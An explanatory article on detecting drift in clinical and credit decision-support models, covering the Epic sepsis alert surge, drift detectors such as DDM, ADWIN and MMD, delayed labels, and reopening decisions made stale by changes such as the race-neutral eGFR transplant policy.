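# Adaptive decision support: detecting change, reopening earlier decisions and correcting outputs

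## How a sound recommendation goes out of date

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person or an organisation remains responsible for the decision. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who may be getting worse, and lenders use them to estimate who will repay. Developers build most of them from records of past cases, so the advice is sound only while new cases resemble the old ones. Adaptive decision support means noticing when they no longer do, finding and reopening the decisions the change affects, and correcting or updating the software without doing more damage.

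### The sepsis alerts of 2020

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. According to Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan health system's committee on clinical AI, the score was the percent chance of sepsis within the next six hours (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Michigan alerted staff when a patient's score reached 6.

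Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems before and after COVID-19 arrived, from November 2019 to April 2020. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Nurses at Michigan reported getting far too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

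The cause of the rise from 9% to 21% is less certain. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which took relatively healthy patients out of the count. Even if none of those patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the rate only to 14% (the old 953 alerts divided by 6,634 patients), which is less than half of the rise. The rest came from additional patients who crossed the threshold. They may have been sicker, in which case many of the alerts were right. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Singh co-signed, say instead that the pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis and that the alerts were spurious. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the letter gives no figures for it, so the case is good evidence of a sudden change in a model's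 output but much weaker evidence of a loss of accuracy.

### From input to label

A recommendation passes through six stages, and any of them can change. In the sepsis case, the inputs are entries in the patient's record, such as temperature and blood results. The model turns them into a score. A nurse or doctor sees the alert and decides on treatment. The action is typically a blood culture and antibiotics, and the outcome is what happens to the patient's organs. The last stage is the label, the true outcome or correct answer against which someone checks the score.

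Changes to equipment can alter the inputs. In one breast-screening system, the recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machine, although the AI model had not changed. The example is cited in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, which Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) wrote for an expert group at the UK medicines regulator. The score also changes when a vendor ships a new version or a hospital moves the alert threshold. Rotalinti and colleagues class a moved threshold as drift, but because the move is deliberate, it seems clearer to call it an update and keep "drift" for changes that somebody has to discover.

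The human decision can also change. Finlayson and colleagues point to radiologists who relied too heavily on computer-aided detection and became worse at spotting disease. The usual action may stop fitting the patient, as when hospitals had sepsis routines designed for bacterial infections but many of their patients had a virus. New treatments change outcomes too. In the supplement to their letter, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite English data in which a heart-disease model's predictions drifted away from the true risks, probably because statin use had spread.

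The label a model is meant to predict can also change with the definition used. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits, with one set of scores from the second version of Epic's model. The share of visits with sepsis was 2.9%, 1.2% or 2.0%, depending on the definition. Payment rules can affect the label too. The paper's supplement describes a study in which recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after Medicare introduced new codes and payment groups, while recorded mortality among those patients fell.

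Labels also arrive late. During the label delay, the time between an output and the arrival of its label, a model can fail without any measurable error. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, organ damage counts if it appears up to 24 hours after the suspected infection, so a hospital cannot rule a case out before then. A lender that counts a loan as delinquent at 30 days past due must wait a month after the first missed payment, and the borrower may pay on time for a year before missing one. Sepsis-3 labels can also be wrong, because "suspected infection" means that a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated for infection is therefore recorded as not having it.

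### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives or in what those data mean. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is how often each pattern of inputs turns up, P(Y) is how often the outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome given the inputs, which is the quantity a risk model estimates. The three are connected:

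P(Y) = Σ P(Y|x) × P(x), summed over every input pattern x

The overall rate of an outcome therefore cannot move unless the mix of cases moves, or the risk at given inputs does.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (2022) reports that the Boston medical centre BIDMC bought several hospitals, one of them in 2019, and that the influx of suburban patients made its algorithm less accurate. This is covariate shift to the extent that suburban and city patients with the same readings run the same risk, and the model does badly because its training data included few suburban patients. In lending, *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of US borrowers with subprime scores (below 620) fell from about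 23% to 18% over the pandemic. A lender's model could in principle stay accurate for every applicant through such a shift, but the number of applicants above its cut-off, and therefore the number of loans, would still change.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) holds. People with the outcome look as they always did, and so do people without it, but the proportions differ. By Bayes' rule everyone's odds then change by the same factor:

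new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

If a disease becomes half as common, going from 4% to 2%, each patient's odds are multiplied by about 0.49, and a patient whom the old model put at 20% has a true risk of about 11%. Acute kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals roughly followed this pattern, though the patients also grew older and took more drugs. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012, and that models built on the 2003 data increasingly overestimated the risk. In lending, the equivalent is the overall delinquency rate. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) shows that delinquency on credit cards and car loans fell to record lows during the pandemic and by early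 2023 had reached or passed its pre-pandemic level.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. If Finlayson and colleagues are right about Michigan, the same fever carried a different risk of bacterial sepsis in April 2020 than in January. For loans, Fox Business, in *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*, relayed a Wall Street Journal finding that credit cards and personal loans opened in mid-2021 went unpaid at rates more typical of borrowers who scored 25 points lower, so the same score had come to mean more risk. Adams and colleagues offer one cause for car loans, which is that higher car prices and interest rates raised monthly payments by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023.

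Whether a change counts as concept drift depends partly on which inputs the model has. Delinquency among subprime car borrowers rose from 12% in late 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023, which looks like higher risk at the same score. Driscoll and colleagues recomputed the 2023 figure using each borrower's late-2019 score and got about 10%. Pandemic relief had lifted many borrowers out of the subprime group, and those who remained were riskier on average. If a model also had the borrowers' earlier scores, much of the increase might show up as a change in the mix of borrowers, with the relation between history and repayment more or less intact.

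Real events tend to cause several kinds of drift at once. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccination, which would lower both the number of cases and the risk of death in each case. They regard working out how much each cause contributes to a model's losses as an unsolved problem.

### What drift does to calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome.

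AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A model can lose its calibration while its AUROC holds steady. Van Calster and colleagues describe how this happened to EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. A hospital that used EuroSCORE only to rank patients by risk would have noticed little change, but by the end a surgeon who quoted its predictions to patients would have overstated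 their risk of death by a factor of 2.7 on average.

A high AUROC does not guarantee usable alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a model with an AUROC of 0.86 that gave six false alerts for every true one, in a hospital population where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. Epic's sepsis model has improved since the pandemic. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. One of the four, Michigan, had gone back to using the original's alerts before it switched to the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from the second version does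 not mean a 60% risk.

### Corrupted data and changes of context

Drift in the strict sense is a real change reflected in the data, but data can also change because of a fault in the system that delivers them to the model. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping site with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Page visits from younger users suddenly drop, and a drift detector (software that flags statistical changes in the data) raises an alarm. The alarm would be the same for three possible causes, each of which calls for a different response. A marketing campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed what younger customers do, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the database format may have damaged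 the feed, in which case the feed needs repair.

A model should not be retrained on corrupted data, because it would learn the fault and be wrong again once someone fixed the data feed. The supplement to the Finlayson letter describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that abruptly lost accuracy when the hospital switched to new data software, which recorded the same measurements in subtly different ways. The researchers fixed the problem by changing how the data was fed into the model.

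Pandemic mortgage relief is harder to classify. Surane's *Fed: Almighty credit score isn't as reliable POST-COVID* reported that homeowners who paused their payments saw their credit scores rise by 14 points on average, against 7 for other borrowers, because credit files treated the unpaid months as paid. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores 'May Lose Some Power' After Covid* (2021) adds that about 8% of borrowers were already behind when they entered relief, and that lenders afterwards reported the vast majority as current. "Current" had temporarily stopped meaning that someone was paying, although no software had failed. A lender that retrained on those months risked learning a relation that would end with the relief.

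A context change happens outside the data stream. It may be a new guideline, an option that is no longer available or a scientific finding that bears on a decision. A drift detector that monitors only inputs, scores and labels can miss it, because all of them may look the same as before.

### Stale models, stale evidence and stale decisions

Kidney transplantation in the United States went through such a change in 2022. Doctors judge kidney function by eGFR, an estimate from a blood test, and a patient not yet on dialysis could start building up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate fell to 20. The formulas in common use raised the estimate for Black patients, one of them by 21%. With that formula, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was given nearly 22 and did not qualify. From July 27, 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which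 sets the rules for the waiting list, prohibited formulas that include race, so the same blood test result could now qualify that patient.

The new formula corrected later estimates but didn't change earlier decisions. Patients already on the list kept the start dates that the old formula had given them, and the rules offered no way to regain the lost time, as OPTN acknowledged in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculations*. A separate policy, in force from January 5, 2023, allowed those dates to be corrected. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) examined how the policy was applied at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where 274 patients were candidates for a correction. The 109 who received one gained an average of 2.7 years of waiting time, while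 nine others died before staff finished the review.

A model is stale when the relation or formula inside it no longer fits the world. Evidence is stale when the inputs for one case no longer describe that case. For example, a sepsis score might use last night's blood count, or a loan approval might use a credit file from before the applicant lost a job. The model may be excellent in both examples. A decision is stale when it still stands although nobody would make it today. Retraining helps with a stale model, and a new blood test or credit file replaces stale evidence. A stale decision stays in force until someone reopens it, which means asking again whether it should stand.

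Stale decisions matter more the longer they stay in effect. A sepsis alert helps or harms a patient within a day or so, which leaves little to reopen a month later. A start date on a transplant list, however, can continue to help or disadvantage a patient for years.

### The loop from detection to update

Adaptive decision support combines these repairs in a loop. Software monitors the data for drift, while staff watch for problems the software misses and for changes in context. Someone then has to establish whether the cause is drift, a broken feed or a new rule. If the organisation has recorded which decisions relied on which model, input or rule, it can find the affected ones, reopen those that could still come out differently and correct those that no longer hold. These corrections to individual outputs and decisions, together with the labels that have arrived by then, help the organisation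 judge whether to update the model or its thresholds and whether to roll back the last update.

The steps of detecting change, reopening earlier decisions and correcting outputs often happen out of order or not at all. In 2020, Michigan's nurses detected the change, and the hospital responded by turning the alerts off. OPTN changed the formula first and created a way to reopen old decisions five months later. Even when every step happens, the outcome labels can mislead, because advice that works changes the outcome. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows what looks like a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

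## Detecting that the data have changed

The nurses at Michigan noticed the surge in sepsis alerts because they were receiving them. Detecting a smaller or slower change requires a statistical test, and the choice of test depends on how soon labels arrive. Software can count the model's errors if labels arrive quickly, but if they arrive late or never, it can only compare recent inputs or outputs with older ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes both as one procedure that measures the gap between a reference period and a recent window and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold. The hardest part is choosing the threshold, because a low one wears staff out with false alarms and a high one lets the model keep making mistakes for weeks.

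### Counting errors as labels arrive

In 2004 Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which follows a model's running error rate. After each labelled case, DDM computes p, the share of errors in all i cases so far, and its standard deviation s:

s = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ i)

DDM stores the error rate p and its standard deviation s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, and an alarm when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min. On stable data, the error rate of a model that is still learning should fall or level off, so a rise of three standard deviations above its lowest value is unlikely to be due to chance. After an alarm, DDM trains a new model on the cases that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning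 as false and changes nothing.

Suppose a model has made 90 errors in its first 900 cases, and that this is its best record so far. Then p_min is 0.10, s_min is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 900) = 0.01, and the alarm level is 0.13. Now the error rate on new cases jumps to 16%. The running rate climbs slowly, because the 900 old cases still count. After n new cases it is, on average:

p = (90 + 0.16 × n) ÷ (900 + n)

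On this path, p + s passes the warning level of 0.12 at case 1,092 and the alarm level at case 1,394, when p is only 0.121. The alarm could easily come 200 cases earlier or later by chance.

So the alarm takes about 500 cases to go off. The delay in days is the time the service takes to see that many cases, plus the wait for their labels. The table assumes that each label arrives 14 days after the output, as it would for a model that predicts death within two weeks. The last column shows the number of errors beyond those the model would have made at its old rate.

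| Cases per day | Days to collect 494 cases | Days until the alarm | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 63 | 38 |
| 50 | 10 | 24 | 72 |
| 500 | 1 | 15 | 450 |

In a small clinic, most of the time taken to detect a change is spent collecting cases. In a large hospital, nearly all of it is spent waiting for labels, while the model continues to score 500 patients a day. Faster labels would therefore speed up detection there far more than a more sensitive detector, which would save very little time.

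DDM detects a change more slowly after a long good record. If the model had made 10% errors over 9,000 cases, the alarm level would be lower, at 0.109, but the same jump to 16% would take about 1,080 new cases to reach it. A run of correct predictions at the start can cause a false alarm. A model with a true error rate of 10% has about a 4% chance of making no errors in its first 30 cases, and if the detector stores that result, p_min and s_min are both zero and the next error sets off an alarm.

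Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams in which the correct rule changed every 1,000 cases. It helped decision trees and neural networks a good deal. On one stream, a decision tree's final error rate was 10% with DDM and 48% without it. The gains were small for the perceptron, a simpler model, and on three of the eight streams DDM made the perceptron slightly worse. They also tested it on Australian electricity prices from 1996 to 1998, where nobody knew whether or when drift had occurred. A tree trained only on the data that DDM kept had an error rate of 10.4% on the final day, against 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. That matched the best result they could find by trying 134 starting points for the training data. On census data from a single point in time, where no drift should exist, DDM raised no alarms.

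In all of these tests, the label arrived straight after the prediction. Hospitals and lenders rarely get labels that quickly, and the table above gives some idea of how much worse the results are when labels are delayed.

### Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running sum of how far each new value lies above the average so far, less a small tolerance:

sum = Σ (value − average so far − tolerance)

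The value can be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. While the error rate is stable, the tolerance makes the sum drift slowly downward. When errors become more common, the sum starts to climb, and the alarm goes off once it is a set distance above its lowest point. With a tolerance of 0.02 and a distance of 10, the jump from 10% to 16% in the worked example sets off the alarm after about 320 cases, compared with 494 for DDM. A shorter distance would set off the alarm sooner but also produce more false alarms. Choosing the tolerance and distance in effect means guessing how large a change is worth detecting.

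Page-Hinkley can also track values other than errors, which makes it useful for risk scores. If the value is the predicted risk minus the outcome, its running sum rises when a model overestimates risk. EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, drifted towards overestimating risk, and a count of right and wrong predictions could easily have missed it.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, removes the need to guess how fast the world changes. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, keep a window of recent values and recompute its length as data arrive. The algorithm tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it drops the older part, and that is the alarm. In the strict form of the test, for a window of n cases split into parts of n₀ and n₁, the limit is:

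limit = √(ln(4n ÷ α) ÷ 2m), where m = n₀ × n₁ ÷ (n₀ + n₁)

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm at any one step. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds, which DDM lacks, on both false alarms and missed changes. However, guaranteeing these bounds makes the test less sensitive. With 1,000 cases on each side of the split and α at 5%, the averages must differ by 11 percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 16% would go unreported. With 10,000 on each side, 3.8 points are enough. Versions used in practice account for how much the values vary and react to smaller changes.

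The choice of detector makes little difference to how soon a large, abrupt change is signalled. CapyMOA, an open-source library for data streams, includes a demonstration of 13 detectors on one stream. All 13 first signalled between cases 1,001 and 1,024, with DDM at 1,004, Page-Hinkley at 1,007 and ADWIN at 1,024. The number of alarms varied more. One of the other ten detectors raised 123, while DDM and Page-Hinkley raised one each. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a benchmark of more than 2,700 experimental configurations in which no detector was best for every type and speed of drift.

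### Detectors that need no labels

The simplest label-free detectors compare one variable in two groups of cases. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test calculates the share of each group at or below each possible value and finds the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 40% of last year's patients were 60 or younger and 47% of this month's are. The gap at age 60 is 7 points. With 1,000 patients in each group, a largest gap of 6.1 points or more would occur only 5% of the time if nothing had changed, so the test signals a change.

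With 100,000 patients in each group, a gap of 0.6 percentage points is enough for the KS test to be statistically significant. A large hospital system will therefore find significant differences in almost every comparison, including many too small to affect a patient. The KS result indicates how sure one can be that two groups differ, but not whether the model still works.

The KS test also handles only one variable at a time, so it can miss a change in how variables go together, such as high fever becoming more common among patients with normal white-cell counts. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole patients. It needs a similarity function, or kernel, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical patients and close to 0 for two very different ones. Then:

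MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If both groups come from the same population, patients resemble the other group as much as their own, and the measured difference is near zero. To judge whether a difference is large, the software can shuffle the patients between the groups many times and count how often a random split gives a difference as big as the real one.

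Either test can run on the model's outputs instead of its inputs. This reduces dozens of measurements to one or a few numbers, with each measurement already weighted by how much it affects the model's score. A change in an input that the model barely uses causes no alarm, which is usually what staff would want. But two changes that push the score in opposite directions can cancel out.

### False alarms from repeated testing

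A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a single test, but a hospital that runs the test every day on stable data should expect about 18 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days is 79%. Overlapping windows don't change the expected total, but they make false alarms come in runs, because a 14-day window that moves forward one day at a time keeps 13 of its 14 days. Testing at 1% cuts the expected number to about four a year but delays the detection of real changes.

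Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor, however often anyone checks it. They can be understood as bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, case by case, that a model's error rate has risen from 10% to 16%. Each error multiplies the money by 0.16 ÷ 0.10 = 1.6, and each correct output multiplies it by 0.84 ÷ 0.90 = 0.933. If the rate is still 10%, the game is fair, because 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.933 = 1. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so an alarm set at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off while the rate stays at 10%.

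If the rate has risen to 16% and the betting began when it changed, the money reaches $20 after about 175 cases. If the gambler had first bet through the 900 stable cases, about a millionth of a dollar would be left when the rate changed, and the alarm would take another 960 cases. Cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts, of which Page-Hinkley is a variant, avoid this problem by restarting whenever the evidence drops below its starting point. They react much faster but lose the lifetime guarantee. A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough, and the designer can only choose how rare false alarms should be.

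Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, applied CUSUM charts to the outputs of two commercial products that read chest X-rays. The study was a simulation on old images, and its authors include staff of the company that makes the monitoring platform. For each finding a product could report, they used baseline cases to estimate how often it should appear in patients of a given age and sex. The chart then accumulated evidence that the odds of reporting the finding had doubled or halved. No formula gives the chart's alarm limit, so they simulated 5,000 stable runs per finding and chose the limit that about 5% of them crossed.

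On 898 X-rays from one NHS trust, the charts gave four signals. One product reported too many cases of one finding and too few of two others, and the second product reported too many mediastinal masses. But each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so eighty charts would give four false alarms on average, and Luis and colleagues did not adjust for the number of charts.

They also looked for individual images unlike the rest, since a single unreadable image can cause a bad error without any drift. The software flagged 78 of the 898 images, and most of these had real problems such as poor positioning. This is useful as a quality check, but it isn't evidence that quality had changed, because slightly under a tenth of any set of images would exceed the threshold.

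### What a label-free monitor found in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test of label-free detection on hospital records. The study used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community, between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within the next two weeks from 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports. The researchers trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020. Nobody used the model on patients, so the study shows what a monitor would have reported but not how staff would have responded.

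To choose a detector, they added artificial noise to the data, swapped some of the inputs, and tried several tests on the result. MMD applied to the model's outputs worked best. They then used it to compare two groups directly, for example patients at academic and community hospitals, and to make rolling comparisons in 14-day windows that moved forward a day at a time. They chose 14 days partly because the average stay was just under two weeks.

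The direct comparisons found no shift between men and women. They found shifts for patients under 65, which were larger at younger ages, and for patients who came from nursing homes or from other acute-care institutions. A model trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but one trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic hospitals.

The length of the window matters because averaging over several months can hide a change that lasts a few weeks. This happened when Subasri and colleagues compared the whole COVID-19 period with the years before it and found no overall shift. The 14-day windows did show shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

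The monitor detected some changes in laboratory testing but not others. At one hospital it detected changes in how many BNP tests (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer tests (a marker of blood clots) doctors ordered. At two other hospitals, the laboratory replaced its troponin test (a marker of heart damage) with a high-sensitivity version in February 2015, and the monitor gave no signal. The paper doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the monitor compared the model's outputs. If the new troponin readings hardly altered the predicted risk of death, there was no change in the outputs to detect, and giving no signal was correct as long as the model also stayed accurate. A change in how often doctors order a test may affect such a model more than a change in the test itself, because ordering the test already indicates how ill the patient seems.

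### The harm to subgroups in Toronto

The shifts that the monitor detected coincided with a fall in AUROC, AUPRC or both. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, averaged over different thresholds. It is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when the outcome is rare.

Performance fell much more for some groups of patients than for others. Around the BNP and D-dimer changes, AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 and AUPRC by 0.26. Around the BNP change, AUROC also fell by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system, enough to take a good model close to chance, and by 0.23 for mental and neurodevelopmental disorders. Around the D-dimer change, it fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases, 0.11 for cancers and 0.09 for circulatory diseases.

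Subasri and colleagues calculated the error margins for these figures by training the model five times from different random starting points, so the margins leave out the chance variation that comes from having few patients in a group. The timing also does not prove that the change in testing caused the loss. Even so, the pattern is a good reason to monitor subgroups separately when they have enough patients, since a hospital that followed only the overall AUROC could miss most of the loss.

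The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subgroup. When the community-hospital model moved to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, its AUROC rose by 0.07 but its AUPRC fell sharply, by 0.26.

### Updating the Toronto model when the monitor signalled

Subasri and colleagues also tested using the monitor to trigger model updates. In a replay of data from March 2019 to August 2020, they compared updates at fixed intervals, updates after a detected shift, and a model that was never updated. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings were a 120-day update window, a 60-day look-back to allow for late labels, and a shift test on 1,000 hospital stays with a significance threshold of 0.01. Training for longer at each update made the model worse because it overfitted the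 recent data and lost what it had learned from older data (catastrophic forgetting). Leaving out patients for whom the model had been wrong did not help either.

The 0.01 threshold also reduces false alarms. Over about 540 daily windows of stable data, a threshold of 0.05 would have given about 27 false signals, and 0.01 would have given about five. The team chose 0.01 because the updated model performed best with it. They appear to have tuned these settings on the same 18 months of data they used to report the benefit, which would make the benefit look larger than it would be on new data.

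The size of the gain is hard to establish. The paper gives a "Delta AUROC" of 0.44 for the COVID-19 period, with a p-value of 0.007. Judging by the wording and the chart's caption, this is the AUROC of the updated model minus that of the locked one. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model could have scored at most 0.56, which is barely better than chance. Yet the paper also reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for several diagnostic groups in test data from 2019 and 2020. A misprint for 0.044 would fit those figures better, though that is a guess. The study is reasonable evidence that the updated model outperformed the locked one during the pandemic, but 0.44 is not a reliable estimate of the gain.

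Training on data from all seven hospitals also raised AUROC by about 0.04 at both community and academic hospitals. A model first trained only on community hospitals improved slightly more at community hospitals, by 0.05. Adding more community data made the model steadily worse at academic hospitals.

### Monitoring many hospitals together

A vendor whose model runs at several hospitals can test for drift in the pooled outputs or in each hospital's outputs separately. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared the two approaches, also in a simulation, for a model that predicts from MRI scans whether chemotherapy before surgery will clear a breast tumour. They took about 300 predictions from four data sources, treated each source as a hospital, and added artificial drift of varying strength and duration.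 They ran KS tests on successive batches of outputs.

They scored each scheme by F1, which combines sensitivity (the share of drifted batches detected) with precision (the share of alarms that were right). Pooled monitoring scored 0.671, while separate monitoring, which compared each hospital's recent outputs with its own past ones, scored 0.774. The pooled test had higher precision (91% against 75%) but detected only 55% of the drifted batches, compared with 86% for the separate tests. These figures are averages over simulated runs that varied a lot.

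Sensitivity was low because the smallest hospital supplied only 18 predictions, or 6% of the total. Even if all 18 had changed completely, the pooled distribution could have moved by at most 6 percentage points. A KS test comparing 300 new predictions with the 235 in the reference set needs a gap of about 12 points, so a change at that hospital alone could not have triggered the pooled alarm.

Separate monitoring is hard to start at a new hospital, which has no past outputs to compare with. When Rafael-Palou and colleagues used the first batch of live outputs as the reference, the method scored 0.685, hardly better than pooling. A scheme that began with the global reference and gradually mixed in the hospital's own data scored 0.743. It updated the reference only after a batch passed the drift test, to keep drifted cases out. A drift slow enough to pass every test could still enter the reference,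 and the monitor would then treat it as normal.

In the simulation, the separate tests also flagged nearly 14% of the batches that contained no drift, although the threshold was 5% and the researchers used a shuffling procedure to get accurate p-values from small batches. With weekly batches, that would be about seven false alarms per hospital each year, so a vendor with 50 hospitals would have one almost every day. The vendor could sort alarms by counting how many hospitals signal at once, which the study uses as a severity score. Simultaneous alarms at most sites suggest a shared cause, such as a new model version, while an alarm at one site suggests a local cause, such as a new scanner.

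Detecting a change also depends on keeping the records long enough. In the chest X-ray study, the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days. Luis and colleagues went to extract the second trust's data after that period, so they could report on inputs and outputs for only one of the two trusts. With the same 30-day limit, a hospital that found a problem in its labels three months after the event would have lost the evidence.

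### Harmless alarms and invisible drift

Critics of label-free monitoring object that it measures the wrong thing. They are right that a shift in the data may do no harm and that a harmful change may leave the data looking the same, though these two problems are not equally serious.

Harmless alarms waste time, and large samples can produce many of them. Testing the model's outputs filters out some. In the Toronto comparison of hospital types, for example, the two groups of patients differed in either direction of comparison, but the monitor signalled only in the direction in which the model failed to transfer. All the shifts detected in Toronto came with some loss of performance, but Subasri and colleagues mostly examined changes that they already expected to cause trouble. The share of everyday alarms that would be harmless is unknown. Even a true alarm does not identify the type of shift,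 on which the right response depends, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*.

Invisible drift is the more serious of the two. When concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, the model's outputs also stay the same, so no test on either can detect the drift. Solozobov illustrates this with a public set of 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A simple fraud model, trained on the first 30 days, scored the payments in five later 30-day windows, while three label-free signals tracked its inputs, scores and uncertainty. When Solozobov added noise to three of the inputs, the signals departed from their normal values in all five windows, whether or not the labels were also altered. In another test, Solozobov left the inputs unchanged and relabelled a growing share of fraudulent payments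 as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%. The signals did not detect this change in any of the five windows.

That last result was certain in advance because the detectors received identical data with and without the change. It illustrates a mathematical limit and doesn't measure how often such drift occurs. The perfect score on the other two tests is also less impressive than it looks, because a detection meant that the combined signal was clearly lower than in the same window without the added noise. A bank can't make that comparison, since it has no undisturbed copy of its own data.

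The same study proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how much a bank still knows about its model while it waits for labels. The score combines the share of cases with labels, the age of the newest labels, the model's reliability and the similarity of recent inputs to older ones. Solozobov treats a score below 0.5 as insufficient, and with no new labels and no drift, the score fell below that level after about 32 days. This figure depends on weights and a decay rate that Solozobov chose, so another bank could reasonably get a different one. The more useful result comes from the last window of the invisible-drift test, where the monitor's estimated score was 0.294, the same as without drift, while the score calculated from the real labels was 0.008.

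Accuracy estimates based on a model's own confidence are unreliable under concept drift. If a model is well calibrated, software can calculate its expected accuracy from its predicted probabilities, without labels. But concept drift breaks the calibration, so the estimate stays high while the real accuracy falls.

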